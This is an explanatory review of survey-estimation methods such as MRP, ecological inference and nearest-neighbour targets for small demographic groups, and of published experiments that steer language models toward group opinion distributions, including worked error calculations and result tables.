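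Ecological inference estimates how groups voted without using surveys, based on how results vary with the make-up of each precinct, the smallest area for which officials report votes. If the Republican share falls steadily as the Hispanic share rises, the analyst infers that Hispanics mostly vote Democratic. For 2020, its estimates typically differed from MRP's by 12 points for white voters and 23 for Hispanic voters. In the median district, it put the gap between white and non-white voters at 43 points, compared with 22 for MRP. The two methods differed most where a group was small, and by more than 40 points for Hispanics in states such as Alabama.

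Florida allows a more direct check. Only Florida and North Carolina ask voters for both their race and their party at registration and publish the records with turnout details. Florida's records give the exact share of Hispanic voters in each district who are registered Republicans, which Kuriwaki and colleagues used their method to estimate from the survey. For Black and Hispanic voters, MRP had a lower error than ecological inference, even when MRP was calibrated only to district totals. This is the closest that election records come to testing estimates for demographic groups, but party registration is easier to estimate than an opinion because the survey took it from official files, which avoided misremembered or evasive answers.

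## Surveys of values, where no result can be checked

MRP's accuracy in elections comes largely from data on past votes and party support. *The Big, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Hoover and Dehghani, 2019) warns psychologists that vote share may predict psychological outcomes less well, and advises them to choose predictors because they relate to the outcome, not out of habit. MRP depends heavily on good predictors, so it may be less accurate for values than for votes.

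### How much countries and demographics explain

*Estimating subnational preferences across the European Union* (Lipps and Schraff, 2021) measured how Europeans' trust in the EU varies. In a 2015 Eurobarometer survey, differences between countries accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in answers, differences between regions of the same country for about 4 per cent, and differences between people in the same region for the remaining 90 per cent or so.

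Regions can still need quite different targets. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, answers have a variance of 0.25. Six per cent of that is 0.015, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 12 points between a country and the European average. Four per cent corresponds to a gap of about 10 points between a region and its country. Knowing a person's region therefore helps to estimate the group's answer, even though it predicts that person's own answer poorly.

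*Modeling public opinion over time and space* (Kołczyńska, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) estimates trust in parliament, political parties and the justice system in 27 European countries. It reports gaps between demographic groups on a probit scale, where the random variation in a person's answers has a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns of the table convert these gaps for a yes-or-no question, assuming evenly divided opinion and groups of equal size. The conversions are upper limits because the model also allows for differences between individuals in the same group, which would make the converted gaps smaller.

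| Groups compared | Gap on probit scale | Gap in points, at most | Share of variation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, where the gap is largest | 0.1–0.2 | 4–8 | 1% |
| Oldest and youngest | up to 0.5 | 20 | 4% |
| Tertiary and primary education: Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | 0.6–1.0 | 24–38 | 6–14% |
| Tertiary and primary education: Greece, Romania, Slovakia, Lithuania | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

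Education would therefore predict trust well in Sweden but hardly at all in Greece. Apart from other political attitudes, the strongest known predictor is the party a person supports, especially whether it won the last election. Kołczyńska and colleagues could not use it because no reliable source gives party support by education for each population.

### What weak predictors do to each method

Suppose none of the recorded traits is related to the answer. A multilevel regression then estimates trait effects close to zero and gives an empty cell roughly the national average. A search for similar people still returns the k closest respondents, who are in effect k people picked at random. The table shows the typical errors if 60 per cent of the country answers "careful" and the cells' true shares typically lie 4 or 12 points from that figure.

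| Estimate for an empty cell | Cells differ by 4 points | Cells differ by 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| National average | 4 points | 12 points |
| Three neighbours | 29 points | 31 points |
| 100 neighbours | 6 points | 13 points |

If the cells are nearly alike, weak predictors do MRP little harm, because the national average is a good estimate for all of them. Using three neighbours would produce large false differences, since two cells with the same true share would typically get estimates 40 points apart. If the cells differ for reasons that nobody recorded, neither method can find the differences. That failure is harder to notice with neighbours, because every cell still gets its own figure, supported by a plausible set of profiles.

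Hoover and Dehghani know of no evidence that a weak MRP model does worse than direct estimates. This fits the theory for the average cell, but pooling can still make the estimate for an unusual cell less accurate.

### Estimates of values and how researchers checked them

Psychologists often work with volunteers who find a research website, and having many volunteers does not make them representative. Hoover and Dehghani simulated this problem with 400 regions and compared MRP with direct estimates. In the strongest version of the problem, three demographic categories made up 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the sample. Errors are on the scale of the simulated answer.

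| Respondents | Bias in who responds | Direct error | MRP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | low | 0.594 | 0.368 |
| 1,000 | high | 0.610 | 0.380 |
| 100,000 | low | 0.056 | 0.041 |
| 100,000 | high | 0.146 | 0.044 |

With a biased sample of 100,000, the direct estimate's error was more than three times that of MRP. The simulation favored MRP, however, because the bias came from a trait with known population shares. If trusting people had answered more often than others with the same traits, MRP could not have corrected the error.

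Hoover and Dehghani then used data from 3,014,859 visitors to Project Implicit, a website that tests people for unconscious bias, to estimate the share of Catholics in each American county. They compared the estimates with a religious census. MRP had a typical error of 9 points and a correlation of 0.73 with the census, while direct estimates had an error of 12 points and a correlation of 0.59. Raking had an error of 10 points, but the better of two versions worked in only 2,155 of 3,105 counties. Religious affiliation is not a value, but it is one of the few related traits for which an independent count exists. The 9-point error, despite three million respondents, also points to the limits of a volunteer sample.

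The same research group used MRP with a synthetic frame to map moral values. *Investigating the role of group-based morality in extreme behavioral expressions of prejudice* (Hoover, Atari and colleagues, 2021) used answers from 106,465 volunteers at YourMorals.org, 71 per cent of them liberal and 16 per cent conservative. The researchers estimated each county's "individualizing" values (care and fairness) and "binding" values (loyalty, authority and purity). They divided each county into 648 cells by six personal traits, including ideology and church attendance, and the average county had about 34 volunteers. A Pew survey of more than 37,000 Americans supplied the associations between traits that the census lacks. The model also pulled each county's estimates towards those of nearby counties.

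No county has an official figure for loyalty or purity, so Hoover and colleagues tested the method on political ideology instead. They estimated the share of conservatives in each county, this time without using ideology or past votes as predictors, and compared it with the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote. The correlation was 0.63, which is respectable for such a lopsided sample but means that the estimates explained only about 40 per cent of the variation in vote share between counties. Even a model that ranks counties well by ideology can misjudge how much their residents value purity.

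Lipps and Schraff had a more direct check, because a second survey had asked 300 people in every region about trust in the EU. They estimated trust in 154 regions from the ordinary Eurobarometer, which is designed to produce only national figures. The last column shows how many estimates fell within the second survey's margin of error. This is different from the coverage of a method's own ranges.

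| Method | Average error | Inside the second survey's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 12 points | about 33% |
| MRP with a synthetic frame that adds left–right position | 9 points | 44% |
| MRP with census data | 8 points | 47% |
| Regression trees with the synthetic frame | 7 points | 58% |

These errors are more than twice MRP's errors of about three points for constituencies and states in the British and American tests. Sampling noise in the second survey would account for only 2.3 points on average. Some of the rest may come from the difference in interview method, since the second survey used the telephone and the Eurobarometer mostly uses home visits.

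Poststratification made almost no difference, probably because the Eurobarometer already had about the right mix of ages, sexes and marital statuses. But when Lipps and Schraff added trust in the national parliament as a predictor in MRP with a synthetic frame, the average error fell from 9 points to 7. They were wary of that model because a predictor so close to the outcome might not work for other questions. A developer who needs only one good target has less reason to worry about that, but still needs to know how common the predictor is in the population.

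The estimates by Kołczyńska and colleagues rest on far more data, with about 1.7 million observations from 1,637 surveys between 1989 and 2019. They come closest to providing targets for demographic groups, because the model divides each country into 18 cells by sex, three age bands and three levels of education. But the model estimates each cell by adding the effects of sex, age and education, with no term that lets a cell differ from the sum. It also stops at age 74 and does not separate rural from urban residents. Reasonable changes to the model and the survey weights made little difference to the estimates, which suggests they are stable, but the researchers had no independent figures to test their accuracy.

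### Surveys that interview people in clusters

To save on travel, many face-to-face surveys choose a limited number of places at random and interview several people in each. The AmericasBarometer, the Asian Barometer and the American General Social Survey all use this design, called cluster sampling. *Improving Subnational Opinion Estimation from Cluster Sampled Polls* uses a 1980 Gallup poll on abortion to show why cluster sampling makes MRP less accurate. The poll had five respondents in Utah, apparently all from one mid-sized city. Only two answered a question about banning abortion, and both opposed a ban. MRP then estimated that Utah had the strongest opposition to a ban of any state, which is implausible for such a conservative place.

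Pooling is meant to protect against tiny samples, but the model treated the Utah respondents as if they came from all over the state. In simulations, clustering did little harm when opinion differed mainly by state, region or race, but a lot when it differed between cities and rural areas within a state, because respondents from one city then represented both.

The same could happen to a demographic cell if all of a survey's older rural women came from two or three villages. According to the textbook formula, clustering reduces a sample of n people to an effective size of

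n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ),

where m is the number of people interviewed in each place and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With 14 people per place and a ρ of 0.04, the figure for European regions, 1,200 respondents count as about 790. People in one village probably agree more than people in one region, and a ρ of 0.1 would reduce the number to about 520. Nearest-neighbour profiles have no protection either. A search that matches on region and type of settlement may well return three women from the same village.

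One remedy is to combine surveys conducted in different places. Adding a second poll to Gallup's reduced MRP's error in four of five presidential elections, by more than 20 per cent in 1972. More interviews in the same places hardly helped in the simulations. The other remedy is to add the type of community to both the regression and the population frame, so that the estimate for rural Wisconsin draws on rural Minnesotans rather than residents of Milwaukee. This cut the error in the same elections by an average of only 2 to 3 per cent. Wu and Stephenson (2023), in *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data*, a review of methods for health research, add that any adjustment for clustering requires a record of each respondent's cluster.

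### When one question means different things

Pooling across countries would give a sparse cell many more respondents to borrow from, but only if their answers are comparable. When a survey asks whether most people can be trusted, "most people" might mean fellow villagers in one country and strangers in another. Even people who understand the question the same way may need different amounts of trust before they say yes.

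The model that Kołczyńska and colleagues use assumes that each person has an underlying level of trust and that thresholds divide this scale into the available answers. Suppose that average trust is 0 in two countries, with a standard deviation of 1. If people say "yes" above 0 in the first country and above 0.5 in the second, 50 per cent say yes in the first and 31 per cent in the second. The answers would be the same if both countries had a threshold of 0 and average trust in the second were lower, at −0.5.

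To get around this, Kołczyńska and colleagues require each survey's thresholds to average zero. In effect, they assume the questions are equally "difficult" everywhere, so any difference in the general level of answers reflects trust. They acknowledge that the assumption could fail, for example if a reform changes what a parliament does, and consider it safer within the European Union than worldwide.

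Setting a target for one country's answers to one question does not require this assumption if all the data come from that country. The problem starts when researchers borrow data from another country. In the example, copying neighbours from the first country would overstate "yes" answers in the second by 19 points. A multilevel regression with an effect for each country can account for that gap if the second country has enough respondents to estimate the effect.

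The model may still misestimate the effects of traits such as education. If education raises trust by 0.8 in one country and not at all in another, a model with a single education effect would estimate something near 0.4 and be wrong in both. The analyst can let the effect vary by country, but then has more to estimate from each country's sample. Kołczyńska and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting every country separately, though they did so mainly because each model already took days to run. Their approach suits countries with many surveys. For a country with one small survey, the analyst would have to draw on data from other countries or accept large errors.

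### Population frames that do not fit

Leemann and Wasserfallen's synthetic frames help where a detailed census is missing, but even a good census may not measure things the way the survey does. The Eurobarometer asks at what age people finished full-time education, while European census tables record the highest level completed, so Lipps and Schraff left education out. Kołczyńska and colleagues kept it by converting years of schooling into levels, with fewer than 12 years as the lowest and 16 or more as the highest.

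They also had to fill gaps in the population figures, especially for the early 1990s. They modelled how education had changed within each age group and sex, drew 100 plausible versions of the population, and combined each with 1,000 draws from the opinion model. The resulting 100,000 estimates include uncertainty about opinion as well as uncertainty about the population, which synthetic frames often leave out.

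If there is no frame, the survey's own weights can substitute for it. Wu and Stephenson describe a method that groups respondents with the same weight into a cell and estimates the cell's size as roughly the number of respondents times the weight. If 20 people have a weight of 3 and 40 have a weight of 1, the first cell makes up an estimated 60 per cent of the population. The method assumes that the sample contains someone from every cell, so it cannot estimate the size of a cell with no respondents. Faults in the weights also carry over to the estimates, and the Eurobarometer's weights do not adjust for education.

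### Estimating several values together

Separate targets for two questions do not determine how often the answers occur together. Suppose that 60 per cent of a group answer "careful" on the trust question and 50 per cent consider religion very important. Anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent could give both answers, and treating the answers as independent gives 30 per cent. If the true figure is 42 per cent, then 84 per cent of the religious members answer "careful", compared with 36 per cent of the others. A model steered with the independent figure would match the group on each question but portray its religious members as no more likely than the rest to answer "careful".

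Goplerud and Auslen (2025), in *Multivariate MRP*, estimate such combinations directly. Their method treats each pair of answers as one option of a single question, so two yes-or-no questions become a question with four options. The probability of a pair (a, b) is

P(a, b) = exp(ψ(a, b)) / Σ exp(ψ),

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The score ψ(a, b) adds up the effects of a person's traits on answer a, their effects on answer b, and a term for the pair itself. Without that last term, the formula would split into two separate models, and the answers would be independent among people with the same traits. Poststratification then works as usual, with a share for each pair instead of each answer.

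To test the method, Goplerud and Auslen combined waves of a large American survey to get about 170,000 respondents on each of six policies, such as abortion limits and a ban on assault weapons. They drew samples of 2,000 and estimated how party and opinion combined in each state. The table compares the method's errors with those of an existing two-stage method, which first predicts a person's party and then their opinion given that party. Negative figures mean the new method's error was smaller.

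| Method | Party and opinion jointly | Opinion within each party | Party alone | Opinion alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate models, assuming independence | +60% | +220% | −14% | −3% |
| Multivariate MRP | 0% | −2% | +1% | +2% |
| Multivariate MRP with each party's earlier share | −10% | −2% | −15% | +2% |

Assuming independence gave very poor estimates for combinations but did no harm for single questions, where separate models did slightly better on opinion. An analyst who needs only one target therefore has no reason to use the multivariate model. The largest improvement again came from an earlier measurement of the same thing, here each party's share of the state in a previous survey.

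Multivariate MRP suits a handful of questions at most, because the number of answer combinations grows quickly. Six questions with four options each have 4,096 combinations, and ten have more than a million. For a whole values questionnaire, weighting or copying complete respondents is simpler, because their answers are already linked. Goplerud and Auslen leave uncertainty out of their tests because the fast approximation they use captures it poorly. They suggest estimating it by refitting the model to resampled respondents.

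### Partial checks

Toshkov's *Exploring the Performance of Multilevel Modeling and Poststratification with Eurobarometer Data* estimates each country's average on ten questions from part of a European sample, then compares each estimate with the average from all of that country's respondents. The same test would work for any demographic group with enough respondents in the full survey, but it cannot reveal a bias that all the respondents share.

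To test the method, an analyst needs a question whose answer is recorded elsewhere, such as church membership. The estimates of Catholics and conservatives in American counties are checks of this kind. Such checks are most informative when the recorded trait is closely related to the value, because the errors in the two estimates are then more likely to be similar.

Estimates can be checked against a later wave of the survey, which has new respondents, but a mismatch can come from errors in the estimate or from real change in opinion. Over three decades, trust in institutions moved within a range of less than 0.6 on the probit scale in Austria, Belgium and the United Kingdom, and more than 1.6 in Greece, Slovenia and Poland. A missed prediction for Greece after the financial crisis would be little evidence about the method's accuracy. The check is more useful for opinions that change slowly,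 and countries' rankings on trust stayed fairly stable.

Referendums on moral issues, such as the Swiss vote on minarets and Michigan's on abortion, come closest to an official count of how many people hold a value. But they are rare, and because ballots are secret, the official results are not broken down by demographic group.

A target could pass all these checks and still poorly predict how people act on their values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave standard value questionnaires to more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and asked them to rank values and respond in realistic situations. The questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted which values people put first in those situations, and the priorities could reverse from one topic to another. A developer who wants a model to advise on caring for elderly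 parents would therefore do better to survey the group about such cases than rely on its general score for tradition.

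## Experiments in steering language models to group targets

A steered model can misrepresent a group because the target is wrong (target error) or because the model fails to match the target (steering error). The survey and election evidence concerns only target error. Steering experiments mostly measure steering error, because they treat the survey's figure for each group as the truth. No published experiment appears to have built an MRP target and a nearest-neighbour target for the same sparse group, steered the same model towards each and compared the results. The evidence on whether a better target gives a better-steered model is therefore indirect.

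### Training on the distributions of groups

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* introduced SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 questions from two American survey programmes. The training part combines 3,229 questions with 22 groups to give about 70,000 targets. The model receives a description of a group and a question, and training adjusts the model to reduce

Σ p(a)·log(p(a) / q(a)),

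where p(a) is the share of the group that chose answer a, q(a) is the model's probability for that answer, and the sum runs over the options. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. It becomes large when the model gives very little probability to a popular answer.

The researchers tested four models on about 500 questions from surveys they had left out of the training data. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers.

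| Model | Best prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Spreading the probability evenly over the options scores 0.178, so prompting barely helped the smaller models. The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 46 per cent, though the averages in the table are 32 to 40 per cent. Even the best fine-tuned model was three times as far from the real answers as a random sample of the group's respondents would be (0.031).

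Each target is a direct estimate. This is reasonable for Southerners, who made up 38 per cent of one survey, but less so for atheists, who made up only 0.6 per cent. In a panel of 10,000, that is 60 people, and a share near one-half estimated from their answers would have a typical sampling error of more than 6 percentage points. The training formula treats both groups' targets as equally certain.

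The training itself, however, pools information across groups, much as a regression does. SubPOP contains no age groups, yet fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on it closed about 45 per cent of the gap between prompting and the human sampling error for age groups, compared with 47 per cent for groups in the training data. Because one model fits all 70,000 targets, random errors in individual targets should partly cancel out, but a bias that all the targets share, such as too many trusting respondents, would remain. Better estimates for small cells may therefore matter less for training a general model than for steering a model towards one group. The researchers leave combinations of traits, such as older rural women, as an open question.

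One of their comparisons did vary target quality, and training on only each group's most popular answer gave much worse results than training on the full distribution. A crude target can therefore produce a worse model, but this comparison is weak evidence about the smaller difference between an MRP target and a neighbour average.

*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defined groups much more narrowly, by 11 traits that include country, age, income, occupation and religion. It kept a group's answer to a question only if all its members agreed. But about two-thirds of its samples had a profile that matched nobody else's, so the rule could not exclude their answers. In a cell where 75 per cent would answer "careful", a lone respondent would give a different answer a quarter of the time, and training would treat that answer as the view of the whole group. In larger groups, the rule removes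 the questions that divide people. Four members of that cell would agree in only 32 per cent of surveys, and the target for "careful" would then be 0 or 100 per cent.

Training rewarded the model for giving the recorded answer, so its best strategy was to always choose the most likely one. For profiles outside the training data, the model was right 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 46.2 per cent for a larger untuned model from the same family and 48.5 per cent for GPT-4o. The test answers had passed the same filter, so these scores don't measure how well the model represents groups whose members disagree.

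### Correcting a model's answers afterwards

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, corrected the models' output instead of retraining them. They had 15 models estimate how groups answered questions in three surveys, including the World Values Survey, then fitted regressions that convert a model's estimate for an answer into a more realistic one. If a model estimated that 60 per cent of a group trust doctors and nurses "a lot" and the true share was 25 per cent, they would use that pair of numbers to help fit the regression. The human figures were again each group's own observed shares.

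The correction raised alignment by an average of 16.3 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. One to ten human distributions could be enough to fit it. The table shows average alignment for the leading model from each of five families.

| Estimate | Prompt names no group | Prompt names the group |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages the model writes, uncorrected | 80.1 | 81.1 |
| Percentages the model writes, corrected | 85.1 | 86.2 |
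| Count of repeated single answers, uncorrected | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Count of repeated single answers, corrected | 84.6 | 84.7 |

Naming the group adds about a point at most. The regression takes only the model's percentage as input, not the group it describes, so it makes the same kind of change for every group, and the estimates for some groups got worse. It mostly corrects an error common to all groups. A more accurate target for one small group would hardly change the correction.

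Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used real answers to correct an estimate of the population average. Their formula is

estimate = λ·(average simulated answer) + average of (real answer − λ·simulated answer).

The first average covers everyone whose demographics the analyst has, and the second covers the people who answered the survey. The analyst chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to minimise the estimate's variance. If the simulated answers are useless, λ is zero and the estimate is the average of the real answers.

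They tested the formula with 100 real answers to each of three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true figure.

| Source of simulated answers | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% |
| Prompt with demographics | 55.6% | 4.3% |
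| Prompt with a persona based on past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% |

The SubPOP average looks poor mainly because of a 181 per cent error on the diet question, which asked about food intake rather than opinions. The errors on the other two questions were 45 and 33 per cent.

The corrected estimates depend nearly entirely on the real answers. Adding simulated answers made 100 real answers only as informative as 101 to 107, on average. With four respondents, the same formula would give little more than a direct estimate from four people. Simulated answers may be more useful as a predictor in a regression across cells, as in the Korean tournament. Krsteski and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of human answers, using most of them for the correction improves the estimate more than using them all for fine-tuning. This gives some support for using scarce survey data to estimate the target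 first.

### Personas built from real respondents

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) represented a country by a sample of its World Values Survey respondents. They turned each respondent's answers about subjects such as religion, authority and family into a short description, or persona. The model answered new questions once for each persona, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave each possible answer. ValuesRAG instead asks for one answer from several profiles at once, which loses the variation between them.

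The researchers tested 12 models on ten countries and measured the error in each country's average answer. For most combinations of model and country, value personas did better than prompts with the country's name or with demographic personas. The gains were largest for countries that are poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana. The error fell quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off.

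The answers still varied too little. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature T, which flattens the probabilities but also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues add a second factor to prevent this:

new probability of option k ∝ p(k)^(1/T) · exp(β·k),

where p(k) is the original probability and β takes whatever value keeps the average unchanged. Suppose that a model gives the five points of a scale 2, 8, 20, 60 and 10 per cent, an average of 3.68. Raising T from 1 to 2 without the second factor lowers the average to 3.43. With it, the average stays at 3.68 and the variance rises from 0.70 to 1.11. The researchers set T for each question using the other questions, and the corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones.

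The correction preserves the average, including any error in it. This was a minor concern here because the personas and the true figures came from the same full national samples, and no small group needed pooling. An empty cell would have no respondents to turn into personas. An analyst could instead draw personas from the whole survey and weight them to resemble the cell, but the choice of weights would then determine the average. This approach would amount to sample matching followed by a language model.

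Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, also found that values work better than demographics, in this case for steering towards individuals. They used questionnaire profiles of 152 Americans and had models give advice in situations where values conflict. Naming the two values most relevant to both the person and the situation worked better than giving the model demographics or the person's full profile of 19 values. Self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to steer towards, so two groups with equally accurate targets could end up with quite different steering errors.

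### What a matched distribution can hide

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) comes closest to testing a perfect target. Six models each simulated 100 people per demographic cell, answering 100 questions from either the World Values Survey or the American National Election Studies. The cells combined up to eight traits, and each contained at least 100 real respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko matched every real respondent to the simulated person with the most similar answers. Their score is the 95th percentile of the distances between these pairs, divided by the same figure for distances between real respondents. A second sample of real people would score about 1, and higher scores mean the simulation leaves out some kinds of people.

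They then rewrote the simulated answers so that the distribution for each question matched the cell's real one.

| Simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, as prompted | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six models, after matching each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model with correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

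Matching the real distributions closed between 29 and 50 per cent of the gap to a score of 1. An MRP or neighbour target would presumably close less, because it only approximates the real distribution. The rest of the gap comes from how answers combine within a person. Separate targets for each question leave this out, but multivariate MRP can estimate it for a handful of questions. Larger models, including GPT-5.4, mostly scored better but never matched the statistical model.

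Gemma 4, Gemini Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 simulated people who were less varied than real ones. The other three models had a different problem on the election survey, where they produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Raising the temperature moved these three further from real people, so a developer should check which problem a model has before adding variety.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found that one method can reproduce a group's answers to single questions more accurately than another, but the relationships between those answers less accurately. They steered Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, towards ten groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, which uses versions of the model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group. OpinionGPT came closer to the real answer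 distributions for eight of the ten groups.

The researchers also calculated which questions' average answers rise and fall together across the ten groups. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for persona prompts, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. Because OpinionGPT learned from Reddit posts, this result doesn't show that training on survey distributions would have the same problem. The measure also depends only on group averages. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members leaves this kind of score unchanged.

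A demographic profile can also make a model treat a person as a typical member of a group. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents. The profiles improved the match with people's real answers for five of the models. The researchers then counted how often a model's answers for a person were closer to the group's centre than the person's real answers were. One randomly chosen member of a group is closer to the centre than another about half the time. For the five models with a statistically clear effect, the model's answers were closer 55 to 83 per cent of the time.

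Good prediction explains some of this. If a model knows only a person's demographics, the guess with the smallest expected error is close to the group's average, and a model that always guessed the average would score nearly 100 per cent on this measure. But good prediction cannot explain all of it, because one model moved towards the group's centre even though the profiles made its answers less accurate. When the target is a group, the harm comes from treating these guesses as a sample of the group, which leaves out most of the disagreement within it.

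Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced the average rate from 66 to 44 per cent. In a preliminary test, adding statements about the person's values to the profile raised GPT-5.1's rate from 81 to 93 per cent. Retrieved value profiles could have the same effect, so developers who use them should check the spread of the answers as well as the average.

### Pooling and weighting in other AI work

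AI researchers already use parts of MRP when they collect human judgements. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) fitted multilevel models to people's ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Race and ethnicity had an effect only in combination with other factors. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Yet the models with these combinations predicted ratings only about as well as simpler linear models. An interaction can matter a lot for one cell but barely change overall accuracy, so a developer who chooses a model by overall accuracy may drop a term needed to predict a particular group's ratings.

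*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies population weights to training labels. In its worked example, two groups each make up half the population, but group A supplies two-thirds of the people who label whether texts are offensive or hateful. The method copies each of group B's labels once, so that each counts twice as much as one of group A's. In simulations, this brought the share of texts labelled offensive close to the figure from a representative set of labellers. Like other forms of weighting, copying cannot represent a group that supplied no labels.

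*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) combines pooling and weighting to estimate how many of a chatbot's answers are good. Few users leave a rating, and dissatisfied users are more likely to leave one. The method groups conversations by topic rather than people by demographics, partially pools the ratings across topics, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations.

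The researchers tested the method on 10,232 answers across 18 topics, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating which answers received feedback. Within a topic, a bad answer could be up to ten times as likely to get a rating as a good one. The true share of good answers was 62.5 per cent.

| Method | Estimate | 95% range | Ranges containing the truth in 50 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
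| Plain average of ratings | 26.2% | none | none |
| Pooling and topic weights | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% | 0 |
| The same, with assumptions about who gives feedback | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% | 50 |

Pooling and weighting alone missed the true value by 26 points, and the narrow range they gave never contained it. When bad answers were no more likely than good ones to get a rating, the same method was off by less than a point. The method was therefore accurate only when the people who responded were typical of their topic, which poststratification also assumes within each cell. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because each topic provides two counts (the number of ratings and how many are positive) but has three unknowns: the share of good answers and the response rates for good and bad answers.

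The third method assumes rough values for the response rates, and it succeeded partly because those values fitted the simulation. It centred the response rate for good answers on 7 per cent, the simulation's average. When bad answers were no more likely than good ones to get a rating, the method was off by 12.5 points because it corrected for a bias that didn't exist.

An analyst could do something similar for the trust question. In the earlier example, half the respondents answered "careful" but trusting people were 1.5 times as likely to take part. If p is the share of respondents who answer "careful" and κ is that ratio, the corrected share is

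κ·p / (1 − p + κ·p).

With p at 0.5 and κ at 1.5, this gives the true figure of 60 per cent. An analyst who knew only that κ was between 1 and 2 could say that the true share was between 50 and 67 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting a narrow one around 50 per cent, because it includes the uncertainty about κ.

### An error budget

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. If target error and steering error are unrelated, they combine as

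total error = √(target error² + steering error²).

The target errors in the table come from the earlier worked example for a small cell.

| Target | Target error | Total if steering adds 15 points | Total if steering adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neighbours | 29 points | 33 points | 29 points |
| 25 neighbours | 13 points | 20 points | 14 points |
| Pooled estimate for an empty cell | 8 points | 17 points | 9 points |

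A steering error of 15 points is realistic for the methods that Kambhatla and colleagues tested. Their corrected distributions had an alignment of about 85, which means a gap of 15 points on a yes-or-no question, although some of that gap is sampling noise in the survey figures. A better target helps more as steering improves. Replacing a target from 25 neighbours with a pooled estimate reduces the total error by only about 14 per cent when the steering error is 15 points, but by about a third when it is 5 points. The target from three neighbours is so noisy that its error dominates in both cases.

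The target error and the steering error may be related. Pooling pulls an unusual group's target towards the average, and Abels and colleagues found that models prompted with a country's name moved only part of the way from their default answers to that country's values. If the two errors are in the same direction, they add, and cutting the target error from 13 points to 8 lowers the total from 28 to 23. If they are in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and the same cut raises the total from 2 points to 7.

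A developer who compares the steered model only with its target would miss this, because the comparison measures only steering error. A direct test of MRP against nearest neighbours would need groups with several hundred members in a large survey. The experimenter would draw a small sample, build both targets from it and steer the same model towards each. The experimenter would also steer the model towards the full-survey distribution, which is hidden from both methods, to measure how much error remains when the target is right.
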